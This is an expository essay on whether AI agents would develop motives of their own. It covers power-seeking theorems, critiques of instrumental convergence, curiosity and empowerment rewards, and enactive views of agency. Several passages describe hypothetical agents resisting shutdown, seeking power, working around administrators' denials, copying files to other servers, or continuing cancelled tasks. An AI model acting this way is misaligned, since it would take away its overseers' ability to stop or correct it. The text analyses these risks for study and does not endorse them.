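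Even a goal that seems modest can lead to endless activity, because an agent may never be certain it has finished. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips and maximises the probability of having done so. Once it has made them, it could still have miscounted, so it checks, and each further check makes it slightly more certain. If checking carries no penalty and no other action would do more for the goal, it keeps checking forever and keeps acquiring resources to check with. A designer who notices the problem could prevent this with a small change, either by making 99% certainty enough or by adding a penalty for each check that eventually exceeds the benefit.

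Russell's and Omohundro's robot examples each show that a particular goal can lead to actions nobody requested. Supporting a claim about almost any goal requires comparing goals in general.

### A theorem about most goals

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, an early attempt by Benson-Tilsen and Soares to state this view mathematically, divides a model universe into regions and lets an agent move resources between them. The agent strips resources from a region it doesn't care about whenever this lets it achieve more elsewhere. It also takes resources from a region it does care about when the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

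The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that the outcome depends on how much weight the agent gives to the region where people live. Designers could make that weight large, and the agent would then move resources towards people. The model shows what happens to things an agent cares little about, but it does not show that humans will be among them.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) kept the agent's surroundings fixed and varied its goal. They modeled the surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of where each action leads. The goal is a reward function, which gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues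 asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

For example, suppose an agent can either switch off permanently or stay on and then settle permanently into one of three other outcomes, A, B or C. It aims for the highest average reward over the long run, so only the final outcome counts. Each of the four outcomes has a value between 0 and 1, drawn independently, with every value equally likely.

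Suppose the value of switching off is $x$. Switching off is best only if A, B and C are all worth less than $x$. Each of them has probability $x$ of being worth less, so the probability for all three is $x^3$. Averaging over every possible $x$ gives:

$$P(\text{switching off is best}) = \int_0^1 x^3\,dx = \frac{1}{4}$$

Staying on is therefore best for 3/4 of the value assignments, because three of the four outcomes that could have the highest value require it. This is true even though the agent places no value on being on in itself. If 99 outcomes required staying on instead of three, staying on would be best for 99% of assignments.

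The result holds only if the agent looks ahead. An agent that cared only about the next moment would ignore the three later outcomes and compare being off with the state that immediately follows staying on. If that state's value were drawn at random in the same way, each option would be better half the time.

The theorem doesn't depend on drawing values evenly from 0 to 1. Any four different numbers, such as 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Switching off gets the highest number in 6 of these, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18, which is again 3/4. Turner and colleagues count rearrangements in this way. By their definition, "most" reward functions favour an action if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour that action as favour the alternative.

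The central step of the proof takes any assignment that makes switching off best and exchanges the value of switching off with the value of A. A now has the highest value, so staying on is best. Different starting assignments lead to different results, so assignments that favour switching off can't outnumber those that favour staying on. The assignments that make B or C best also favour staying on, and the swap produces none of them, so more assignments favour staying on than switching off.

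Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game ends on a single final screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of outcomes. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to die immediately, even though most of them are unrelated to Pac-Man's normal score.

They also define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the best result it could get from there, averaged over many possible goals. An agent that has switched off has a power of 1/2, because it can only ever get one random value. An agent that can still choose among A, B and C has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random values.

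An action that leads to more power isn't always the better choice. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, one action leads to power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of the random goals. The same numbers arise in a building where the north room has one prize and a corridor to the east room, which has two. An agent in the north room can reach all three prizes, so it has more power there. But the best prize is in the east room two times out of three, and in those cases the agent should go straight to the east room.

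### How training changes the numbers

No company draws an agent's goals at random. Suppose that training has made the agent in the worked case more willing to switch off, so that the value of switching off now lies evenly between 0.5 and 1. The other three values are as before. The calculation becomes:

$$P(\text{staying on is best}) = 1 - 2\int_{1/2}^{1} x^3\,dx = \frac{17}{32} \approx 53\%$$

This modest change removes most of the advantage of staying on. If training raises the lower limit from 0.5 to above about 0.54, switching off becomes best more often than not. At 0.8, staying on is best for only about 26% of assignments. The theorem is still true, because most rearrangements of the values still favour staying on. But training has made some rearrangements much more likely than others, so counting them equally no longer predicts what the agent will do.

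Turner and colleagues recognise that designers try to specify good reward functions, but say it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The worked case gives this reply some support. If the agent could choose among 99 outcomes after staying on, and training still placed the value of switching off between 0.5 and 1, staying on would be best about 98% of the time. So training that is almost sufficient when an agent has few options could be badly inadequate if the same agent had many.

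That figure assumes the 99 values are independent, but real goals tend to treat similar outcomes alike. Suppose A, B and C are three versions of the same job and always have the same value. The agent then has one chance at a high value instead of three, so staying on is best for half of the random assignments, and for only a quarter after the training described above. The number of options matters only to the extent that the goal distinguishes between them.

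Thorstad makes a related objection with a thought experiment called Dreamland. He replaces the single off state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different kinds of sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. In the worked case, nine such states would make entering Dreamland best for 9 assignments in 12. If counting outcomes predicts behaviour, designers can make agents harmless by adding enough of these states. But counting outcomes was already a poor way to predict behaviour if a sensible agent would see that the states are all much the same.

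The best answer is probably to accept that a sensible agent wouldn't care about the sheep. This gives up the claim that the number of states determines whether an agent avoids being off, but it doesn't affect Russell's argument. The coffee robot avoids Dreamland because it can't deliver coffee there, however many states Dreamland has. An agent's reason to avoid being off depends on whether being off prevents it from getting something that counts toward its goal, and for many useful tasks it does.

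Thorstad also asks why an agent's moral motives should play no part. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. If the moral values of these acts were rearranged, helping would be the wrong choice in most of the arrangements, but this is no reason to expect a decent person to do anything else. He adds that existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgments. This is evidence that they understand morality, but understanding isn't enough to motivate an agent, as the case of the flooded town showed. It would be equally wrong to assume that training can't supply the motive, and the theorem doesn't settle whether it can.

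### Optimal policies and trained networks

Even if the goals were right, a trained agent might not behave like an optimal one. An optimal policy by definition takes account of every consequence, including those nobody has observed. But if no training problem involved an off switch, training never rewarded the agent for avoiding one or for leaving it alone, so its behaviour near a switch depends on how it generalises from other situations.

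Turner and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their proofs cover only optimal policies in finite environments, and they note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex ones. They still expect their main conclusions to hold more widely. In a later paper that Thorstad quotes, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli suggest that different reward settings might train different internal goals into a capable agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change that person's priorities. If so, most settings would still produce agents that tend to seek power.

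Thorstad replies that this is a conjecture that needs its own argument, and he is right that the theorem doesn't provide one. A network can earn high reward without adopting reward as its goal, and it may have no single goal. The 3/4 in the worked case is the share of value assignments for which staying on would be best, not the probability that a trained agent would choose to stay on. To estimate that probability, researchers would have to train agents with different rewards and observe what they do when someone tries to switch them off.

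### Useful to have and worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow finds another gap in the argument. Something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't think the money is worth the effort. Likewise, an agent that has to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to develop new technology or hoard resources first, because that would delay the delivery.

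Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources so easily that the drawbacks would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small has already assumed something about the agent's desires. This is true, but it may make little difference in practice. A software agent that can rent a second computer in a few seconds loses very little time on most tasks, whatever else it wants.

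Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random over all the ways the world could turn out. He proves that in a single decision between two actions, her desires are equally likely to favour either one. This is consistent with the 3/4 in the worked case, because the advantage of staying on there comes entirely from the agent's ability to choose later. If a lottery picked A, B or C for the agent instead, staying on would be worth the average of three random values, and switching off would be better exactly half the time.

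Gallow finds the same advantage in decisions with several stages. In one of his examples, each day Sia can either take that day's prize and end the game or wait for a different prize the next day. She should take the first prize only if she prefers it to all the others. With four prizes, and her desire for each drawn at random in the same way, she should wait 3/4 of the time. Gallow concludes that random desires make Sia more likely to choose actions that give her more choices later, actions that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, actions that preserve her desires.

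Gallow denies that these tendencies add up to a general tendency towards survival. In his counterexample, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Because playing leads to more choices than the safe option, a Sia with random desires is likely to play. The tendencies can also conflict, since a future with more choices is often less predictable. Gallow told commenters on a draft that he had no idea which would be stronger in a particular case.

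The Russian roulette example works because the safe option keeps Sia alive but ends her choices. Shutdown usually ends an agent's choices along with its operation, so survival and later choices go together in the worked case and in many real ones. Gallow's objection is stronger against the rest of Bostrom's list, because whether new technology or extra resources would increase an agent's useful choices depends much more on its task.

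Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, examines the premise that acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have. He asks what "promotes" means. Philosophers have proposed that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, or if it fits the goal in a suitable way. Sharadin argues that neither account supports the premise, and that accepting either weakens the case for expecting disaster.

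He objects to the word "extreme" as much as to "promotes". A coffee robot can improve its chances by carrying a spare battery, but it doesn't follow that it can improve them by taking over a power station, which would take years and provoke a military response. The claim that it shouldn't let someone switch it off halfway to the café needs a much weaker premise. If the robot is the only one fetching the coffee, staying on makes success more likely in any ordinary sense of the phrase.

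Sharadin also points out that philosophers have long used instrumental convergence to reach hopeful conclusions. On a common reading of Kant, people have reason to help each other because everyone, whatever their aims, will sometimes need help. John Rawls argued that people with different ideas of a good life would all want certain basic goods and would agree on fair principles for sharing them. An artificial agent that depended on people for electricity, repairs and permission could have similar reasons to cooperate.

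Bostrom accepts that an agent may sometimes serve its goal best by promoting human welfare, but he warns that its behaviour would change as soon as it expected to do better by other means. This makes the balance of power between an agent and the people around it as important as its goal. A weak agent and a strong one could both want to calculate more digits of pi, but only the strong one would have reason to take computers by force.

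Much of the dispute between Bostrom and his critics is about whether superintelligent machines would destroy or overpower humanity. Thorstad stresses that an agent could resist shutdown, or value keeping its options open, without seeking nearly that much power. He points out that most people want money, but few rob banks to get it. The critics' arguments against catastrophe do little to rule out much smaller ways of going beyond instructions, such as copying a file to a second server or finishing a task after being asked to stop.

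### Whether hard problems select for tenacity

The argument so far starts with an agent that already plans towards a goal. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a reason why training would produce such agents. Companies want AI systems that solve hard problems, and a system will solve more of them if it persists after setbacks and designs experiments to learn what it doesn't know. These tendencies help in many subjects, so training on almost any set of hard problems should strengthen them.

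In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares are cautious about how much tenacity a particular problem needs. They allow that a simple drug might cure Alzheimer's disease, and that an AI with very good intuitions about drugs might find it without much persistence. Cancer seems to them more likely to require a system that deeply understands human biology, and they expect ageing to require a dogged and strategic one. They also cite OpenAI's model o1, which behaved in a driven way in a computer-security exercise although OpenAI had trained it to solve general puzzles, not to hack.

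They compare this with human evolution. Prehistoric people who persisted in getting hot meals and sharper axes had more descendants than people who lazed around. Evolution gave humans a separate desire for food, though it could have given them a single desire for descendants and left them to work out that food would help. Their desires served reproduction well enough for a very long time, until people became clever enough to invent birth control. A trained system might likewise persistently pursue something that only roughly matches what its developers rewarded.

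The claim that training on hard problems rewards persistence is convincing, but it is less clear that the persistence would spread beyond the problem. The supplement mentions the chess computer Deep Blue to show that a machine can pursue an objective doggedly without any human-like passion for it. Deep Blue is just as good an example of narrow persistence. It searched relentlessly for winning moves, but it considered only chess moves, so it never looked for ways to stop its operators from unplugging it. A program that searches for mathematical proofs can likewise run for weeks without considering anything outside mathematics.

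Developers can also limit how long a system persists. If training subtracts a little reward for every step and ends each attempt when the system submits its answer, the system gains nothing by continuing after it has solved the problem. It may learn to work hard until it succeeds or runs out of time, and then stop. Human hunger evolved under different conditions, because people who lost interest in food for good after one meal would have died. As Drexler argued, training normally contains no comparable reward for lasting from one task to the next.

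Narrow persistence is harder to achieve when nobody can list the necessary steps in advance. A system that is trying to cure ageing might need laboratory equipment, money, and the cooperation of hundreds of people over several years. It will probably fail if its developers allow only a fixed set of actions. But if they let it find its own methods, it will run into spending limits, refused requests, and people who want to pause the project. A system that has learned to get around setbacks may treat these as setbacks to get around too.

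A software agent faces the same difficulty on a small scale. A command may fail because a program has crashed or because an administrator has denied access, and the error messages can look similar. If training rewards only the finished task, it rewards the agent for getting around both. Developers who want an agent to persist only within limits have to include training tasks in which the correct response to a denied request is to stop and ask, and reward that response. The agent must then recognise kinds of limits it never met in training, which may be harder than learning to try again.

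This kind of persistence is not the same as having priorities of one's own, since an agent that works around an administrator may care only about its assigned task. Cancelling the task halfway through would be a useful test, because it removes the value of the result, as illness removed the value of the rats' food. An agent with bounded persistence would stop, while one that had come to want solved problems for their own sake, as people came to want hot meals, would keep working on the cancelled problem or look for another.

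## The view that motives can be engineered

Researchers have already built agents to look for problems nobody gave them. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists and roboticists have tried to make machines that explore, play and practise without being given a task. Most of these machines use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and a training procedure makes the ones that led to reward more likely. The reward usually measures success at a task, such as points in a video game. An intrinsic reward instead depends on the agent's own learning or abilities.

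*An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation with two students, one who does mathematics homework out of interest and one who does it for a good grade. It also cites a stricter definition: an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, regardless of their meaning. A reward for entering a room that looks unlike earlier rooms fits this definition, but a reward for entering the room with the treasure does not.

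### Curiosity as prediction error

An agent can't easily learn a long task if the reward comes only at the end. Suppose it has to find a vest in a maze of nine rooms and scores a point only when it gets there. Until it reaches the vest by chance, it has no way to tell which actions help. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, added a second reward for reaching situations that the agent had failed to predict.

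Their agent uses two prediction networks. One looks at two successive views of the game and guesses which action the agent took between them. To do this, it learns to summarise each view as a list of numbers, called features, that preserve what is relevant to the agent's actions. The other network takes the current features and the chosen action and predicts the next features. The intrinsic reward at time $t$ depends on the error in this prediction:

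$$r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\phi(s_{t+1})$ stands for the actual features of the next state, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$ stands for the predicted ones, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the reward. Suppose there are two features, $\eta$ is 1, and the network predicts (0.2, 0.5) for the view behind a door. If the actual features are (0.8, 0.5), the reward is half of 0.6 squared, or 0.18. The network learns from the mistake, and after several visits it might predict (0.7, 0.5). The reward is then only 0.005, and the agent would do better to try another door.

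When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, the version without curiosity never learned to find it, while the curious version learned to find it in every training run. From 350 steps away, the curious version succeeded in about two thirds of its runs.

Pathak and colleagues then removed the outside reward. With curiosity alone, an agent learned to cross more than 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* It also learned to dodge and kill enemies, though nobody had rewarded it for either. One possible reason is that an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game, which soon becomes predictable. The agent never got past a pit 38% of the way through the level, because jumping across required a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

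Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tried the same idea in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. During training, the agents received neither the score nor a signal that the game had ended. They still scored higher than an agent acting at random in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they summarised the screen. With more computing power, a Mario agent discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, the rallies became so long that they broke the software running the game.

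In a few games, curious agents did worse than random ones. Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents usually score well because game designers use new things to lead players through a game. Few offices or factories are laid out this way, so the results may not predict well how useful a curious robot would be there.

The agents also avoided dying, although dying carried no penalty. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. This looks like the instrumental goal of staying in operation, and it appeared in trained networks, not just in a theorem about ideal planners. But the behavior depended on what came after death, because death was "just another transition" for the agent, as Burda and colleagues describe it. If the game had shown new scenery after every death, the same reward would have encouraged the agents to die.

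An experiment by Pathak and colleagues makes it harder to say that such an agent acts out of curiosity. They trained an agent on the first Mario level and ran it on the third with learning switched off. The curiosity reward affects behaviour only by changing the network's weights, so it could no longer influence the agent. The agent still used the exploration skills it had learned, covering an average distance of 319 units, compared with 42 for an agent trained only on the third level.

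When the researchers switched learning back on, the agent did worse. It kept reaching a point it couldn't pass, and it could already predict everything before that point. This left it almost no reward to learn from, and its behaviour slowly degenerated, which Pathak and colleagues compare to boredom. A bored person can decide to leave at once, but the Mario agent needed more training before its behaviour changed. In that respect it resembled the rats that kept pressing the lever out of habit.

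### Watching random noise

Some things stay unpredictable however long an agent watches them. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent rewarded for failing to predict the exact picture could watch the leaves forever, even though they make no difference to anything it does. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows only static.

Burda and colleagues define the reward in general as $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the agent assigned to what happened. Suppose a television switches at random among eight channels. An agent that understands it perfectly assigns each channel a probability of 1/8, so it receives a reward of $-\log_2(1/8) = 3$ bits for every switch. It receives no reward in a familiar corridor, because it knows what comes next. The agent therefore keeps receiving the full reward for watching the television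 after it has learned everything there is to know about it.

Pathak and colleagues' features solve part of this problem. Moving leaves don't help the network identify which action the agent took, so it isn't trained to represent them. When the researchers replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise, the agent still found the vest every time. An agent that predicted raw pixels did much worse.

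This protection works only against noise the agent doesn't control. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The picture now depended on the agent's actions, so features designed to capture the effects of those actions could include the television. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

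### Learning progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a different solution in 1991, which was to reward an agent only for things that are hard to predict but learnable. One way to do this is to reward improvement instead of error. If $\bar e$ is the agent's average prediction error over some period, its learning progress in an activity is:

$$\text{learning progress} = \bar e_{\text{earlier}} - \bar e_{\text{recent}}$$

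Suppose a robot can face a blank wall, watch random noise or push a ball it hasn't seen before. Its errors might be as follows:

| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Watching noise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Pushing the ball | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A robot rewarded for its current prediction error would watch the noise, while one rewarded for learning progress would push the ball until its predictions stopped improving and something else became more rewarding.

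*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a system of this kind, called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. It groups similar situations and measures progress separately in each group. Without the groups, a robot could turn from the noise to the wall, and the system would count the fall in its error from 0.9 to 0 as learning. In one experiment, a robot on a baby's play mat began with things that were easy to learn, gradually moved to harder ones, and avoided situations where it could learn nothing.

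Learning progress is harder to measure than error. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure it, so they chose prediction error despite its flaws. The robot on the play mat had much less to keep track of than an agent that learns from a video-game screen. In some subjects, a learner also makes no visible progress for a long time and then improves suddenly. An agent that chooses what to study by its recent progress might give up on such a subject just before it would have succeeded.

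### Empowerment

Most people would say that it is better to own a corkscrew than not to own one, even if they have no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to introduce a motive for keeping one's options open. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define empowerment as the maximum amount of information that an agent could send from its actions to its own sensors through the world around it. For a single step, the formula is:

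$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a_t)} I(S_{t+1}; A_t), \qquad I(S;A) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

$A_t$ is the agent's action and $S_{t+1}$ is what its sensors register next. $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the sensor reading, and $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference, $I$, is how much information the reading gives about the action. The maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

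If every action has one certain result, empowerment is simply the logarithm of the number of different results. Suppose a robot on a grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is, and its sensors register its position. In the open, its five actions lead to five different squares:

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{open}} = \log_2 5 \approx 2.32 \text{ bits}$$

In a corner, walls block two of the moves. Trying either of them leaves the robot where it is, just as staying does, so it can reach only three squares:

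$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{corner}} = \log_2 3 \approx 1.58 \text{ bits}$$

A robot that maximises empowerment would therefore leave the corner without being told to. If it were shut inside a single square, its empowerment would be $\log_2 1$, or zero. Empowerment increases when the robot looks further ahead. In the open, it can choose two actions in a row in 25 ways, but these lead to only 13 different squares, so its two-step empowerment is $\log_2 13$, or about 3.70 bits.

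Random noise does not attract such an agent. Suppose the robot stands on ice and slides to one of five squares at random, whatever it tries to do. Its next position is uncertain by 2.32 bits, and knowing its action does not reduce that uncertainty, so its empowerment there is zero.

Klyubin and colleagues also applied the idea to a cart with a pole hinged to its top. Engineers often test programs by telling them to keep the pole upright. Klyubin and colleagues instead gave theirs only the physics of the cart, its sensors and actuators, and the instruction to maximise empowerment. Salge and colleagues list pole-balancing among the problems solved using empowerment. The cart has much more influence over an upright pole, which a small push can tip either way, than over a fallen one.

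Empowerment is a poor substitute for curiosity. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent with many options would stay where it is, even if it knew little about the rest of its environment. It would also avoid useful work that reduced its options, such as driving a van down a narrow dead end to deliver a parcel. An agent that could reach every state from every other would have no preferences, because every state would have the same empowerment. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

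Empowerment could also be a dangerous motive. Bostrom's and Turner's agents seek options only as a means to other goals. An agent that maximises empowerment values options for their own sake, even after its work is finished. Salge and colleagues say that this gives it a natural aversion to death, since a dead agent can't influence anything. They also describe situations in which one agent can increase its empowerment only by reducing another's. Such a conflict could easily arise when a person tries to switch the agent off.

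Even without naming a goal, the designer strongly influences what the agent will prefer. In one simulation, an agent could push a box but couldn't perceive it, and every position had the same empowerment. When the researchers let the agent perceive the box, positions near it became more valuable, even though the agent's abilities hadn't changed. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes this choice in its formula as a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future the agent seeks to control.

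### Agents that set their own goals

A curious Mario agent explores without representing a specific goal. Later researchers use a typology from Oudeyer and Kaplan's *What is intrinsic motivation?* (2007) to separate rewards for knowledge, such as prediction error and learning progress, from rewards for competence. An agent that seeks competence sets itself a goal and earns reward for mastering it. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call such agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal".

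They define a goal as a pair:

$$g = (z_g, R_g)$$

Here $z_g$ is a compact description of the goal, and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress towards it. If a robot's goal is to move a toy block to a certain spot, $z_g$ could be the coordinates of the spot, and $R_g$ could give 1 when the block is within a centimetre of it and 0 otherwise. A goal can also be a sentence, such as an instruction to grow any blue object, in which case $R_g$ checks whether the agent has carried it out.

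An autotelic agent observes its situation, chooses a goal, tries to reach it and records what happened. It then calculates its own reward and uses the result to improve its skills. Depending on the design, it may also change how it represents and chooses goals. It can choose the goals on which it is making the most progress, so that it practises tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard.

Failed attempts are useful too. Suppose the robot tries to push the block to the left side of the table but sends it to the right. The same movements would have succeeded if the goal had been the right side, so the agent can relabel the record with that goal and learn from it. This method is known as hindsight learning.

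Autotelic agents vary widely in how much engineers specify for them. The simplest choose from goals, and use tests of success, that engineers have defined in advance. More advanced ones learn how to describe goals, which goals are possible and how to recognise success. Colas and colleagues count an agent as autotelic as long as it selects its own goals.

Whether a system meets this definition depends on what counts as part of the agent. Before each round of training, the game-playing program Agent57 selects how much weight to give the game's score and how much to give intrinsic rewards. Its developers treated the mechanism that makes this choice as separate from the agent. Colas and colleagues observe that if the mechanism is counted as part of the agent, Agent57 would qualify as autotelic with the same code.

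This makes it hard to draw a sharp line between given and self-chosen goals. It matters more whether the agent chooses its goals based on what it has learned. A program that picks goals at random has no more reason to choose one than another, wherever the random choice is made. An agent that stops practising a movement because it has mastered it is using its own skill level to decide what to do next, which is a modest form of goal autonomy.

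### Goals without rewards

All of these designs use a number to rank situations for the agent. The philosopher Aaron Sloman thinks motives don't need one. His *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* (2009) distinguishes goals that an agent adopts because they bring reward from goals that arise simply from its architecture, the way its parts are organised.

For example, a household robot might have a mechanism that adds "find out what is inside" to its list of goals whenever it sees an unfamiliar container. The mechanism works like a reflex, but it produces a goal instead of a movement. The robot doesn't expect to enjoy opening the container, and no score goes up when it does. Once it has the goal, the robot can plan how to reach it, postpone it when something more urgent comes up, or drop it if the container turns out to be transparent and empty.

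This is one way to fill the gap between motivation and goal in Luck and d'Inverno's account. It could also describe some animal behaviour. If young animals that investigated unfamiliar objects tended to survive, evolution could have favoured a mechanism that created the goal of investigating them. The animals wouldn't need to know that this was useful, or be rewarded each time.

The ranking the robot needs to weigh opening the container against its other goals is not a reward, although a sceptic could call it one. It only has to determine which goal comes first. It doesn't have to be the reason the robot has the goal, or train the robot to form more goals of that kind. The two designs would also behave differently if opening containers stopped being rewarded. A robot that had learned to open them for a reward would gradually stop, while one with a fixed goal-making mechanism would keep wanting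 to look inside.

### Intrinsic rewards for language models

More recently, researchers have tried to give language models intrinsic rewards, but it is hard to define what is new to a model already trained on much of the internet. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reviews several attempts. Some measures that take little compute reward unusual wording as if it were useful exploration, so a model can increase its novelty score by writing incoherently. This resembles the noisy-TV problem, except that the model produces the noise itself.

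One method in the review, i-MENTOR, calculates a reward from prediction error over a whole reasoning sequence and applies it only when the attempt was incorrect. This should encourage the model to try new approaches when it is failing, without drawing it away from approaches that work. The review suggests that a model's confidence may be a better sign of whether it needs to explore than any measure of novelty. It also warns that simply adding an intrinsic reward to the task reward can distort what the model learns.

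*WorldLLM* (2025) uses curiosity differently, as part of a theory-forming process that improves a language model's understanding of its environment. This is closer to the early research on curious machines, because the aim is better knowledge and not just more correct answers. Random variation in a model's output is no substitute for this kind of investigation, as the title of *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) indicates. Developers can also tell an agent in its prompt to be curious, but this does not change its weights.

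Other systems have language models invent their own training problems. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that these systems then filter or optimise the problems using explicit measures of interest, rewards or programs that check the answers. Without such filters, a model might not choose well. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that models and people choose different goals when they direct their own learning.

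Most of this work uses curiosity to make models better at tasks that people give them. A model that learned to try several proofs during training may do the same when a user asks for a proof, but this is little reason to expect it to start a mathematics project unprompted. The Mario experiments are better evidence that an intrinsic reward can produce sustained activity without a task, though in a much simpler agent.

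### Whether a designed motive is the agent's own

Critics see an engineered curiosity signal as one more program. *Is this machine playing?* makes a version of this objection to the whole field, from curiosity rewards to autotelic agents. These systems can behave in many ways without a fixed task, but engineers still design the signal or generator that defines what counts as progress. On this view, the Mario agent did have a task, which was to maximise the error in Pathak and colleagues' formula, and it looked free only because that task wasn't about Mario.

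Defenders answer that evolution produced our own motives in much the same way. Salge and colleagues point out that an animal that gets burned moves away because it feels pain, not because it has considered the effect on its health and its risk of death. Evolution supplied pain as a stand-in for those dangers. Curiosity may be a similar stand-in, since learning about the world often helps an animal survive, even if it brings no immediate benefit. People may also use a signal like the one in Oudeyer's robot. In 2021, Alexandr Ten and colleagues reported that people monitor their own learning progress when they explore out of curiosity.

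The defenders' comparison answers the objection about origin, but it doesn't show that every signal an engineer installs becomes a motive of the agent. Whether a signal becomes a motive depends on what it does once installed. In the Mario agent with learning switched off, the curiosity reward explained how the agent had come to explore, much as evolution explains why people like sugar, but it didn't influence any of the agent's choices at the time.

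By contrast, an agent that calculates its empowerment before each move leaves the corner because the open square has a higher value, and it would stay if the values were reversed. An autotelic agent trying to move a block also acts to achieve a result, and it can replace that goal once it has mastered it. Both agents have motives in the ordinary sense we use to explain behaviour, even though engineers wrote the formulas.

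An engineer can remove the Mario agent's curiosity by setting $\eta$ to zero, as critics could point out, but people's motives also depend on things that others can change. For example, a drug restored an apathetic patient's interest in rewards, and few people would have said that the interest belonged to the doctors rather than to the patient.

The critics have a stronger argument, which is that an engineered motive does not benefit the agent. A curious animal that learned where to find water was more likely to survive and have curious offspring. The Mario agent gains nothing from reaching the eleventh level, and it would be no worse off if its curiosity led it into a pit a thousand times. Some engineers try to address this with homeostatic rewards, which depend on keeping internal quantities such as battery charge within safe limits. Their critics reply that a number representing hunger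 is still only a number unless the machine really has something to lose.

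## The view that only self-maintaining systems have motives of their own

The enactive approach is a school of cognitive science that explains minds through the way living things keep themselves going. Its supporters think an outcome can be good or bad for a system only if the system has to act to continue existing. They therefore think a bacterium has something at stake in what it does, unlike a chess program. They consider it crucial that an animal dies if it ignores its hunger for long enough, while a program with a number representing hunger keeps running whatever that number is, unless somebody has written a rule to stop it.

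### Jonas and the need to keep going

The philosopher Hans Jonas contrasted organisms with things like stones, which last as long as nothing destroys them. An organism constantly uses up matter and energy and has to replace them. In a 1968 essay quoted in *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), Jonas wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". He also thought that an organism has an identity of its own, while an artefact's identity depends on people. A clock is a single thing because people who want to know the time treat its parts as one, but a cell holds itself together whether or not anyone is observing it.

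In 2002, Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela combined Jonas's idea with the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, as Barrett recounts in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*. In a cell, chemical reactions build a membrane, and the membrane keeps the ingredients of those reactions together. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency*, argued that self-production alone can't explain how things come to matter to an organism. If a cell only kept producing itself until it fell apart, it would be either alive or dead, and nothing short of death would count as a change for the worse. Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, an organism's ability to regulate itself in relation to the limits within which it can survive. For example, a bacterium shows adaptivity when it swims away from a poison before the poison kills it.

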